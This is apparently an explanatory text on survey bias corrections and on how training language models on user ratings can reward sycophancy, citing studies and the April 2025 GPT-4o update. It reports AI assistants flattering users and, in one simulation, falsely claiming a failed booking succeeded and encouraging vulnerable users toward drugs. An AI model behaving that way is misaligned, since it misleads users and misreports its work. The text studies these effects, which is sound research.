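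Other formats pay people for truthful answers. In the *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each person answers a question and predicts how other people will answer it. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose people typically predict that 80% will agree to a $20 donation, and 70% do. A yes then scores ln(70/80) = −0.13 and a no scores ln(30/20) = +0.41. The scoring rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who wouldn't donate expects more refusals than donors do, so she thinks "no" is the answer most likely to be more common than predicted. When Menapace and Raffaelli compared hypothetical choices with purchases at a grocery store, the truth serum reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

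A simpler approach, *inferred valuation*, is to ask respondents what other people would pay, because they have less reason to make strangers look generous than themselves. Loomis reports that this removed the bias in two laboratory experiments. It is most promising for goods with a moral side, such as organic beef, where people want to look good.

If researchers have the good available to sell, they can make the answer binding. In *A De-biased Direct Question Approach to Measuring Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, Hofstetter, Miller and colleagues (2020) asked 277 students at a Swiss university to state the most they would pay for a gym bag. They then drew a random price for each student, who had to buy the bag at that price if it was no higher than the amount she had stated. Her stated amount affects whether she buys the bag but not the price, so she does best by telling the truth. If the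 bag is worth 13 francs to her, she may have to buy it for 18 if she states 20, or miss the chance to buy it for 10 if she states 8. Fifty-five students had to buy a bag, and only one refused. This method measures real payments more than it corrects stated values, and its main use is to check the other methods. Researchers can't use it for goods they can't sell, such as a clean lake or a product that doesn't exist yet.

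### Making the answer count

Researchers can make a survey consequential by letting the answers affect a real decision, instead of appealing to people's honesty. In a small New England town, a survey about a water-supply project was going to influence whether the town manager held a vote on it. The share who said yes in the survey didn't differ detectably from the share who voted yes four months later.

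Vossler and Watson compared a survey in a Massachusetts community with the actual vote on a property tax for open space and historic preservation. In the survey, 50.7% said yes, compared with 53.5% in the vote. Among respondents who believed the survey would have consequences, 57.4% said yes. The full survey predicted the vote well, and counting only these respondents increased the error slightly, from 2.8 points to 3.9. Perhaps people who like a project are also more inclined to think their answer will help it pass.

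It also matters which consequences people believe in. Mitani and Flores argued in 2010 that an answer should change the chance of getting the good and the chance of paying for it equally. Suppose a yes raises the first chance by a and the second by b. For someone who values the good at v dollars and faces a charge of t dollars, the expected gain from saying yes is

a × v − b × t

so she should say yes whenever v is greater than (b/a) × t. If she thinks the bill is only half as likely to arrive as the good, she treats a $20 charge like a $10 charge. Surveys on renewable energy fit this pattern. People who believed more strongly that their answers would influence policy stated higher values, while those who believed more strongly that they would have to pay stated lower ones. A script that stresses only the influence on policy could therefore increase the overstatement. Haghani and colleagues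 consider the evidence on consequences in choice experiments mixed.

### Counting only confident answers

With a *certainty scale*, people who say yes rate how sure they are, often from 1 to 10, and the researcher counts the unsure ones as saying no. Champ and colleagues proposed this in 1997, in a study of donations to remove roads from the north rim of the Grand Canyon. They thought much of the bias came from people who didn't know what such a thing was worth to them.

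Suppose researchers ask 100 people whether they would pay $20 to protect a rainforest. Sixty say yes, and 35 of those rate their certainty at 8 or above. In a matched group of 100 people who are actually asked for the money, 33 pay. The ratio of stated to real acceptance is 60/33, or 1.82. Counting only the confident yes answers lowers it to 35/33, or 1.06.

Suppose the researchers get the same answers about a local cycling path and a distant museum, but 50 people would actually pay for the path and only 20 for the museum.

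| | Rainforest | Cycling path | Museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say yes | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Say yes at certainty 8 or above | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Really pay | 33 | 50 | 20 |
| Ratio before the correction | 1.82 | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| Ratio after the correction | 1.06 | 0.70 | 1.75 |

The cutoff works well for the rainforest. For the path, it turns a 20% overstatement into a 30% understatement, so the uncorrected answers were more accurate. For the museum, it leaves the figure 75% too high. Researchers cannot distinguish the three cases using the survey answers alone.

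Certainty correction has done better than cheap talk in real studies. Of ten estimates that Loomis reviewed, certainty scales eliminated the bias in six, reduced it in two and over-corrected it in two. In the regression by Atozou and colleagues, which controls for other features of the studies, certainty correction lowers the ratio of stated to real value by almost half and cheap talk lowers it by about a quarter.

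That record may make cutoffs look more accurate than they are, since researchers who can see the real payments can pick the cutoff that fits them. Loomis reports that counting answers below 7 as noes matches donations reasonably well. But he warns that donations can be lower than what people would truly pay, and a cutoff that matches them would then be too strict. Researchers without real payments can report the result at several cutoffs, as Champ, Moore and Bishop do. If a project is worth its cost even when only the most confident answers count, the choice of cutoff doesn't matter.

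In *What Differences Do Certainty and Cheap Talk Make*, Koford asked people to value higher education and found that taking their certainty into account reduced willingness to pay to between a quarter and a third of the original figure. That correction is right only if people had overstated their values three- or fourfold. Koford also found that people who said yes after a cheap talk script were more certain of their answers, so a certainty cutoff that works in an ordinary survey may remove too few answers in a survey with a script.

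Haghani and colleagues cite evidence that irrelevant information can shift the ratings. Researchers also disagree about how to use the ratings in choice experiments, and Beck and colleagues found in 2016 that the wrong procedure can make the bias worse. In a study of flood protection, accounting for uncertainty even raised the estimated willingness to pay.

### Learning from some real choices

Researchers who can observe a few real payments don't have to guess a cutoff. In CVM-X, a method that Fox and colleagues introduced in 1998, researchers survey a large group and invite some of the respondents to a laboratory to bid real money for the same good. Suppose the survey average is $60, and the laboratory group first states an average of $50 and then bids an average of $40. The *calibration factor* is 50/40, or 1.25, and dividing the survey average by it gives a corrected value of $48. The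 method needs a good that researchers can hand over in a laboratory, so it is hard to use for the public goods that most need surveys.

*Joint estimation* combines stated and real choices in one statistical model. Suppose 60% of commuters say they take the existing bus, but only 40% do. In the same survey, 80% say they would take a faster bus. The stated odds of taking the bus rise from 60/40, or 1.5, to 80/20, or 4, so the extra speed multiplies them by about 2.67. Applying that multiplier to the real odds, 40/60, gives odds of about 1.78, so the model predicts that 64% of commuters would take the faster bus. The model takes current ridership from real behavior and the effect of speed from the survey. Full models also account for stated choices being more or less random than real ones.

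Combining stated and real choices in this way suits choice experiments, which often measure tradeoffs between features better than total demand. Haghani and colleagues conclude that joint models mostly outperform models based only on hypothetical choices. In a study of smokers, Buckell and Hess found that correcting stated choices with real ones substantially changed forecasts of the tobacco market. But if people in the survey exaggerate how much they care about a feature such as speed, the forecast will also be wrong. For a new kind of good, there may be no real choices to combine with the stated ones.

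### Whether corrections carry over

A calibration factor would be far more useful if researchers could measure it once and apply it elsewhere. Fox and colleagues warned that a factor measured on goods that suit a laboratory may not fit public goods. Cummings and Osborne recorded votes on four public causes under one procedure, which allows a rough test. For land conservation in Georgia, 42.6% voted in favor hypothetically and 25.3% did so when the vote was real, a ratio of 1.68. Dividing the other hypothetical shares by 1.68 predicts real shares of 27.6% for the Albuquerque guide (the actual figure was 29.7%), 40.6% for the rainforest (48.9%) and 12.8% for the path (24.5%). The prediction is close for the guide, 8 points too low for the rainforest and only about half the real share for the path.

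Sometimes the correction goes in the wrong direction. Loomis and two colleagues found that hunters valued deer and elk licenses at about 50% less than their purchases at different prices implied. The hunters may have feared that a high answer would lead to a higher fee. If a license is worth $100 and hunters state $50, dividing by the typical ratio of 1.35 lowers the estimate to $37.

A technique's effect can also depend on the person and the kind of good. Several studies found that cheap talk works mainly on people who are unfamiliar with the good. Atozou and colleagues found that methods applied after the answer reduced the ratio of stated to real value by about 55% for private goods but only 29% for public ones. Penn and Hu, however, found that cheap talk works better for public goods.

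In 2014 Loomis hoped that a good enough meta-analysis would let researchers calculate the right correction factor from a survey's features, but this would require agreement on which features matter. When Atozou and colleagues compared six earlier meta-analyses in 2019, three had found significantly less bias for private goods than for public ones, one had found significantly more, and another had found no reliable difference. The results for student samples also conflicted. Until researchers resolve these differences, a factor taken from another good or population is little more than a guess, and even a small sample of real payments for the good in question is a better basis for correction than a large literature about other goods.

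### Lower answers and better answers

About half of the 56 studies that Haghani and colleagues reviewed did not compare their results with real or more realistic choices. In those studies, researchers assumed that people overstate their values and counted a lower answer as an improvement. This assumption can mislead, as shown by Tilley and colleagues' study of cash payments to improve public hygiene in Africa. They asked people how much money they would accept to take part, and gave some of them extra time to think. Those people asked for less. When the program ran, the amounts both groups had named proved too low, and the group with more time had been further off.

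Even a correction that gets the total right can be wrong about individuals. In the rainforest example, suppose researchers later make the real request to the same 100 people, and 33 pay. All 33 had said yes in the survey, 20 of them confidently and 13 unsurely. The uncorrected survey is wrong about the 27 people who said yes but don't pay. The corrected survey is wrong about 28 people: the 15 confident people who don't pay and the 13 unsure people who do. The correction improves the ratio from 1.82 to 1.06 but doesn't make the survey better at identifying who will pay.

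The correction changes 25 unsure yeses to noes. Each change removes an error if the person wouldn't pay and creates one if she would, so the correction reduces errors only if fewer than half of the 25 would pay. Champ's theory that uncertainty causes the bias makes that plausible, but researchers can't confirm it by comparing the totals of two separate groups. They would have to follow the same people from answer to payment.

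Dividing everyone's answer by the same factor has a related limitation, because it leaves people in the same order. If one person states $40 and another $20, the first person's corrected value is still higher, even if she was only being polite and the second person meant it.

Hofstetter and colleagues' gym bag study shows that correcting an average can make the distribution less accurate. Besides the students who made binding offers, they asked 270 others to name a price with no obligation and 279 to accept or reject a randomly chosen price. The named prices were too high on average. The yes-or-no answers were not, apparently because people shifted toward whatever price they saw, and the effects of high and low prices largely canceled out. The researchers therefore subtracted the difference between the two averages from every named price. This brought the average closer to that of the binding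 offers but worsened the overall fit. The largest gap between the named prices and the binding offers, measured as the share of students willing to buy at a given price, grew from 18 to 26 percentage points.

A fuller version of the correction, which added random variation and one more adjustment, cut the largest gap to 14 points and left no detectable difference in the averages. That is a real improvement for a shop deciding how many bags to order, but the shop can't use random variation to identify which student would pay more.

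## Why training on ratings can raise approval while benefit falls

Rating errors distort training when they favor some replies over others. If raters overrated every reply by the same amount, training would be unaffected, because a reward model learns only from differences between replies. A reply can score highly because it is good or because people overrate it, and optimizing harder for high scores produces more of both.

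### Picking the best-rated of 16 replies

Suppose the approval a reply receives has two parts:

R = Q + F

Q is the quality of the reply and F is flattery, meaning whatever pleases the user without making the reply any better. The benefit to the user is

B = Q − cF

where c is the harm done by one unit of flattery. For a compliment on a birthday poem, c may be 0. It could be 2 or more when praise persuades someone to quit her job. Suppose also that Q and F vary independently from one reply to the next, and that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so that zero stands for an average reply.

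Now an assistant writes 16 replies to the lunch entrepreneur's plan, and the developer keeps the one with the highest approval. This is *best-of-N sampling*, which developers use in its own right and researchers use as a simple stand-in for training. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. The variances of Q and F add up to 2, so the standard deviation of R is √2, or 1.414, and the winner's approval averages 1.766 × 1.414, or about 2.50. Quality and flattery vary equally, so on average each supplies half of that lead. The expected benefit is therefore

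1.766 × (1 − c) / 1.414

| Harm from flattery (c) | Approval | Quality | Flattery | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.50 | +1.25 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| 1 | +2.50 | +1.25 | +1.25 | 0 |
| 2 | +2.50 | +1.25 | +1.25 | −1.25 |

Approval rises by the same amount in all three rows, so a developer who has only ratings can't tell which row describes her situation. Quality rises in every row too. The winning reply is better written and better reasoned than the average one, so a test of those skills would show an improvement even where users end up worse off. Choosing from more replies makes the loss larger. With c at 2, choosing the best of 4 leaves the user worse off by 0.73, and choosing the best of 16 leaves her worse off by 1.25.

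### The condition for a loss

The same calculation works for other numbers. If approval and benefit follow bell curves together, the best-rated of N replies has an expected benefit of

e_N × Cov(R, B) / SD(R)

Here e_N is the average highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution (1.766 for 16 draws), and Cov(R, B) is the covariance of approval and benefit. The covariance is positive when replies with above-average approval tend to bring above-average benefit. Selecting on ratings helps users if the covariance is positive and harms them if it is negative. In the example, the covariance is Var(Q) − c × Var(F), or 1 − c.

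Flattery can therefore reduce benefit even when it is only mildly harmful. If the 16 replies are all competent and differ mainly in tone, the variance of quality might be only 0.25, and benefit falls once c exceeds 0.25. The threshold also depends on how much of the quality a user can see. A programmer who runs the code sees most of it. The entrepreneur, who can't check the delivery arithmetic, might notice only a fifth of the difference between good and bad analysis. Her approval is then 0.2Q + F, the covariance is 0.2 − c, and benefit falls once c exceeds 0.2.

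Reinforcement learning follows a similar rule. In the ideal case, it weights each reply by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's score and β is the drift penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that a trait becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with this weight among the starting model's replies. Under weak training (large β), the trait's covariance with the score itself determines whether it becomes more common. Under strong training (small β), rare replies with extreme scores can reverse the result. Suppose every critical reply scores 1, while nine in ten flattering replies score 0 and the tenth scores 5. The flattering replies average 0.5, so weak training (β = 10) cuts the odds of flattery by about 4%. Strong training (β = 1) multiplies those odds by about 5.8, because it gives far more weight to the replies that score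 5.

The theorem also implies that training can't amplify a behavior the starting model never shows. For example, if no candidate reply flatters the user, training has no flattery to select.

Real training departs from the model in several ways. Reward models learn from limited data, and training only approximates the ideal weighting. The harm from flattery may also not be proportional to its amount. A little warmth could make criticism easier to accept, so training would help users at first and start to hurt them only as it became heavier.

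The value of c also differs between people, so average benefit can rise while some people lose. Suppose flattery is harmless to 98% of users and c is 2 for the other 2%. Picking the highest-rated of 16 replies for each user raises average benefit by about 1.20, but users in the 2% lose 1.25 each.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced an extreme version of this in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip but failed, and the user couldn't see the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of traveling. In another, users discussed personal problems such as the temptation to take drugs, and some of them rewarded encouragement.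 Even when those users were 2% of the total, the assistant learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues built these settings so that harmful replies would win approval, and the background descriptions hinted that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the assistant. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to find and exploit such people if they exist, but it doesn't measure how many real users would reward this behavior.

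### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

The update included an additional reward for thumbs ratings, fresher data, better use of the assistant's memory of past conversations and other changes. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial by itself, but it believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

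Two changes that are harmless separately can together reward flattery, as in this made-up example. Suppose the primary reward is Q − 0.5F, which penalizes flattery, and the thumbs signal is Q + F. Adding the thumbs signal at a weight of 0.4 gives 1.4Q − 0.1F, which still penalizes flattery. Halving the primary reward without adding the thumbs signal gives 0.5Q − 0.25F, which does too. Making both changes gives 0.9Q + 0.15F, so flattery now increases the reward.

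Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users seemed to like the updated model in small live comparisons (A/B tests). Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had asked them to look for. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

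By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. It later said it would also let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests looked good.

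The episode, including the good test results, fits the selection model well, but it doesn't establish that the thumbs signal was the cause. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part." It published neither the ratings nor any measure of the effect on users, so the size of the harm is unknown. People can like a reply and still complain about the assistant. User feedback was among the signals OpenAI monitored that weekend, and it also helped reveal the problem.

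### What Claude users rated highly

The 2026 study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues has much larger numbers. They used AI classifiers to look for three kinds of risk: that a conversation could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgments with the assistant's, or lead them to act against their values. For example, an assistant might confirm that a user's neighbors are spying on him, declare someone's partner a narcissist, or write every message in a courtship.

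In 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software.

The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had higher approval than the overall baseline.

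The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Approval stayed high among users who had acted on false beliefs, but was well below the baseline among those who had acted against their own values or made judgments that weren't their own. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message the assistant wrote, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

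The low ratings are less informative than they look, because expressions of regret were among the signs the classifier used to find these cases, and people who say they regret following advice will naturally rate it poorly. Still, the contrast supports the idea that users mark an assistant down only for harm they notice before they rate it, so ratings fail when a user still believes a false story. That is the reason for the experiments that simulate hindsight before asking for a rating.

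Most of the flagged conversations show only a potential for harm. Users also rated each conversation as a whole, so a high rating may reflect approval of something other than the risky part.

A more serious limit is that the study could compare only different conversations, while the selection model concerns different replies to the same request. The study couldn't show how the same user would have rated another reply. Suppose 1,000 users who want reassurance get validation 900 times and a challenge 100 times, and give a thumbs-up to 85% of the validating replies and 90% of the challenging ones. Another 1,000 users get validation 100 times and a challenge 900 times, and approve of 65% and 70%. Each group's approval rate is 5 points higher for challenges, but overall, validation gets 83% approval and a challenge only 72%, because the users who are easier to please receive more of the validation.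 Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each subject area, which makes this explanation less likely, but users also differ within a subject. Trials that randomly assign people to more or less sycophantic assistants avoid this problem.

Sharma and colleagues did compare replies to the same request in another test, which used a reward model instead of users. They wrote 3,600 artificial conversations, kept the 360 most likely to draw out a harmful reply, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Then they picked the reply that scored highest on a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing from more replies did not much change how often the chosen reply was harmful.

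In the selection model's terms, the covariance was close to zero. This reward model had apparently not learned the preference shown in users' thumbs-ups, perhaps because its training also rewarded honesty and harmlessness. But it didn't steer the assistant away from harmful replies either, although better ones were often available. The test is weak evidence either way, because the conversations were artificial and the AI grader sometimes gave nearly identical replies different labels.

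### How much flattery raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study also led by Mrinank Sharma, examined the comparisons that developers train on. The researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how each feature affected the rater's choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was among the best predictors of which reply raters preferred. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful replies also had an advantage.

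The same study tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive defense of the misconception above a bare statement that the user was wrong 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the defense, but for the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time.

Training against this reward model had mixed effects. For example, when users attributed a poem to the wrong poet, best-of-N sampling made the assistant less likely to repeat the mistake, while reinforcement learning made it more likely.

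Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid before comparing the replies. They took the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more validating and subtracted the share in which it was less validating.

| Source of comparisons | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
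|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid raters | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment raters in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The differences are in percentage points. Anthropic's raters favored agreement mainly where it was justified, and the international raters slightly favored correction where the user was wrong. Overall, the most common result in all three sources was that the two replies were equally validating. These figures don't fit well with the idea that people simply like being agreed with.

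The exception is Chatbot Arena, a website where people put their own questions to two models and vote for the better reply. Its visitors strongly preferred replies that validated moral and interpersonal claims the grader considered invalid. They are the group most like the users who press thumbs-up buttons in an ordinary assistant. The websites and instructions differed too, so the gap can't all be due to who was rating. Still, the gap suggests that reassuring results from paid raters may not apply to feedback from users.

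A reward model doesn't always favor agreement when most raters do. Shapira and colleagues explain that the average score depends on how lopsided the votes are. Suppose raters prefer agreement by 60 to 40 in nine pairs of responses out of ten, and prefer correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the average lead for agreement is 0.9 × ln(60/40) − 0.1 × ln(99/1), or about −0.09, so correction scores slightly higher. Near-unanimous objections to terrible advice in a few pairs can outweigh a mild preference for flattery in the rest.

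Shapira and colleagues tested what reward models had learned, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, so the reward models favored correction on most of them. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made the assistant more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest. This is the most direct support for the mechanism, because the researchers measured the reward models' preferences first, and those preferences then predicted whether selection would increase or reduce sycophancy.

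### Whether preference training is the main cause

An assistant may already be sycophantic before anyone trains it on ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, the models' average score was about the same after they learned from example answers as at the end of training. Training on preferences, which came after the example answers, raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

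Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples may matter more than raters' preferences. Their evidence is good for these models, but it doesn't establish whether the same is true of commercial models, which are far larger. Many of the example answers also came from leading commercial models that had already been through preference training, so the examples could reflect raters' preferences too. In all three models' preference data, the chosen replies showed stronger internal signs of sycophancy than the rejected ones.

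The finding is compatible with the selection model, which requires some flattering replies to choose from, but these can come from any source. It is evidence against assuming that whenever an assistant is sycophantic, users' ratings are the cause. In one of the three models, the largest rise on a test of agreement with users' opinions came after preference training, in a stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

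Replacing human raters with an AI grader can create the same pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on rubrics that emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained on rubrics that de-emphasized them. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect. Values chosen at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

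### Current models

Sycophancy is still common. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The messages covered 30 decisions, such as how to invest some money, and in each the user leaned toward one option. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The earliest models were somewhat less slanted, but there has been no significant trend since 2024. This measure therefore doesn't show that competition for users' approval is pushing companies toward ever more sycophantic models.

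A slanted list of arguments is a mild form of sycophancy, and models can improve on more serious forms while slanting lists as much as before. In tests from November 2025, Anthropic had one AI model play a user over dozens of exchanges and another grade the transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70 to 85% lower than the earlier Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions.

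Giving an assistant information about its user can also make it more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before her message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI had noticed that memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

The Claude models did much worse when Anthropic asked them to continue older conversations that real users had shared, in which an earlier model might already have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 corrected course appropriately 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. Anthropic attributes the difference between the models to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, found in testing that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5.

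## Experiments that measured both approval and outcomes

Some randomized experiments measure both what people think of an assistant and what happens to them. They can show whether flattery leaves people worse off, which tests of how often an assistant flatters people can't. Ratings from real users can't show this either, because the users who receive validation may just be easier to please, a problem that random assignment removes.

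### A more accurate assistant that people liked less

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) created four assistants from one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by varying its instructions. The baseline had no special instructions. The "objective" assistant was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. The mildly sycophantic one was told to support the user and criticize only gently, and the strongly sycophantic one was told to agree even when the facts contradicted the user.

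All four assistants did about equally well on a test of general knowledge, but they differed when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. By the end of these exchanges, the objective assistant was still right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the mild flatterer 44.7% and the strong one 8.7%.

Next, 200 people each discussed three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the assistants. On five-point scales, average satisfaction was 3.76 for the objective assistant and 4.41 for the baseline. People also found the objective assistant less respectful than any of the others, and trusted it less than the baseline. Neither sycophantic assistant scored significantly higher than the baseline, which already agreed with users a great deal.

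The outcome measure came from a separate group of 198 people. They drafted two emails, one about a wrong pair of headphones and one about noisy neighbors, and revised them after feedback from an assistant. An AI grader scored the drafts from 0 to 5. Scores rose by about 0.3 points on average, and final quality didn't differ detectably between assistants. After adjustment for the first drafts, the objective assistant's users scored 0.03 points higher than the baseline's users, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to +0.18.

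The experiment shows lower approval for a more accurate assistant, but it does not show that this assistant helped people more. A complaint about headphones gives an assistant few chances to mislead anyone, so accuracy may have made little difference. The people who rated the assistants were also not the people whose emails were graded. The instructions changed the assistants' tone as well as their willingness to disagree, so participants may have disliked the objective assistant's manner.

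People became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of policy discussions with the objective assistant and 3.6% of those with the baseline. Whether that helped them depends on whether they had been too confident, which the study didn't measure.

### Quarrels and apologies

An assistant that takes the user's side in a quarrel can affect what the user does next. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it in an eight-turn chat. Half talked to an assistant that endorsed what they had done, and half to one that disapproved.

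People rated the endorsing assistant's replies 0.46 points higher in quality on a seven-point scale. They also trusted it more and rated themselves 0.61 points more likely to return to it. They were 1.03 points more convinced that they had been in the right, and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. The effects on their judgments and intentions were larger. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an endorsing one. In one of these experiments, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply. Those participants rated the reply more highly, but believing it came from a human made no detectable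 difference to how much it swayed them.

People who say they are willing to apologize may not do so, and an apology isn't always the right outcome. Reddit verdicts gave a standard for who was at fault in the imagined disputes, but the live chats had none. Cheng and colleagues explained in a 2025 preprint of the same work that they had deliberately asked about ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to people's stated intention to return to the AI.

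The study also had no neutral assistant, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The 0.49-point gap could therefore have arisen because endorsement made people less willing to make up, criticism made them more willing, or both. A later experiment with 1,099 people included a neutral assistant. After one conversation, people who had talked to a sycophantic assistant neither blamed the other person more nor considered that person's perspective less than those who had talked to the neutral one. Blame and willingness to apologize are different measures, but this result suggests criticism produced part of the gap.

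### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran that later experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. For their main trial, they recruited 1,400 American adults and analyzed data from 1,364. They assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. They chose topics where agreement might do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

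After each session, people who used the sycophantic assistant found the conversation more helpful, felt better and felt more understood than those who used the neutral one. They also expressed a stronger intention to act on its advice.

Over the three weeks, the two groups didn't differ detectably in emotional well-being, time spent with other people, or how well they felt other people understood them. The sycophantic assistant's users were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 for the other group. The difference is equivalent to 19 in every 100 people answering one point lower.

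The researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. They think an assistant that makes people feel understood without effort makes friends and family seem less satisfying by comparison. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the assistant by a margin of 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 in the sycophantic group. The smaller margin fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the trial didn't vary the margin separately.

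In another of their experiments, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three unlabeled assistants and picked one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them. People who chose it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Similarly, when 391 people rated either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant after one conversation, the sycophantic one scored higher for emotional support but no better for practical advice. The size of the gap between approval and benefit may therefore depend on what the developer asks people to approve of.

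### Following advice without feeling better

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether acting on advice, which takes more commitment than pressing a button to rate it, is a better sign that the advice was good. The study had 2,302 participants in the United Kingdom. Most talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies.

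Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem reported following the advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions. People who had said right after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to do so.

The researchers combined health and mood questionnaires into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby. At follow-up, the two groups did not detectably differ. People who had followed advice about a problem were also no more likely than people who had followed advice about a hobby to say the advice had made them feel better.

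Among participants who had discussed a problem, those who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't. The same was true in the hobby group, where the difference was, if anything, larger. People who are ready to make changes in their lives may both follow advice more and feel better anyway. A developer who saw only the users who had discussed a problem would probably conclude that the advice worked.

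The trial is good evidence that acting on advice doesn't show that it helped, but weaker evidence that the advice was useless. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial couldn't compare advice with no conversation. A better job application might not lead to a job within three weeks, and even if it did, the benefit might not show up in a general well-being score. Most participants raised fairly minor problems, and the researchers filtered out harmful replies before anyone saw them.

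### Developers who thought they were faster

Outcomes are easier to measure in programming, where researchers can time the work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 experienced developers working on software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use.

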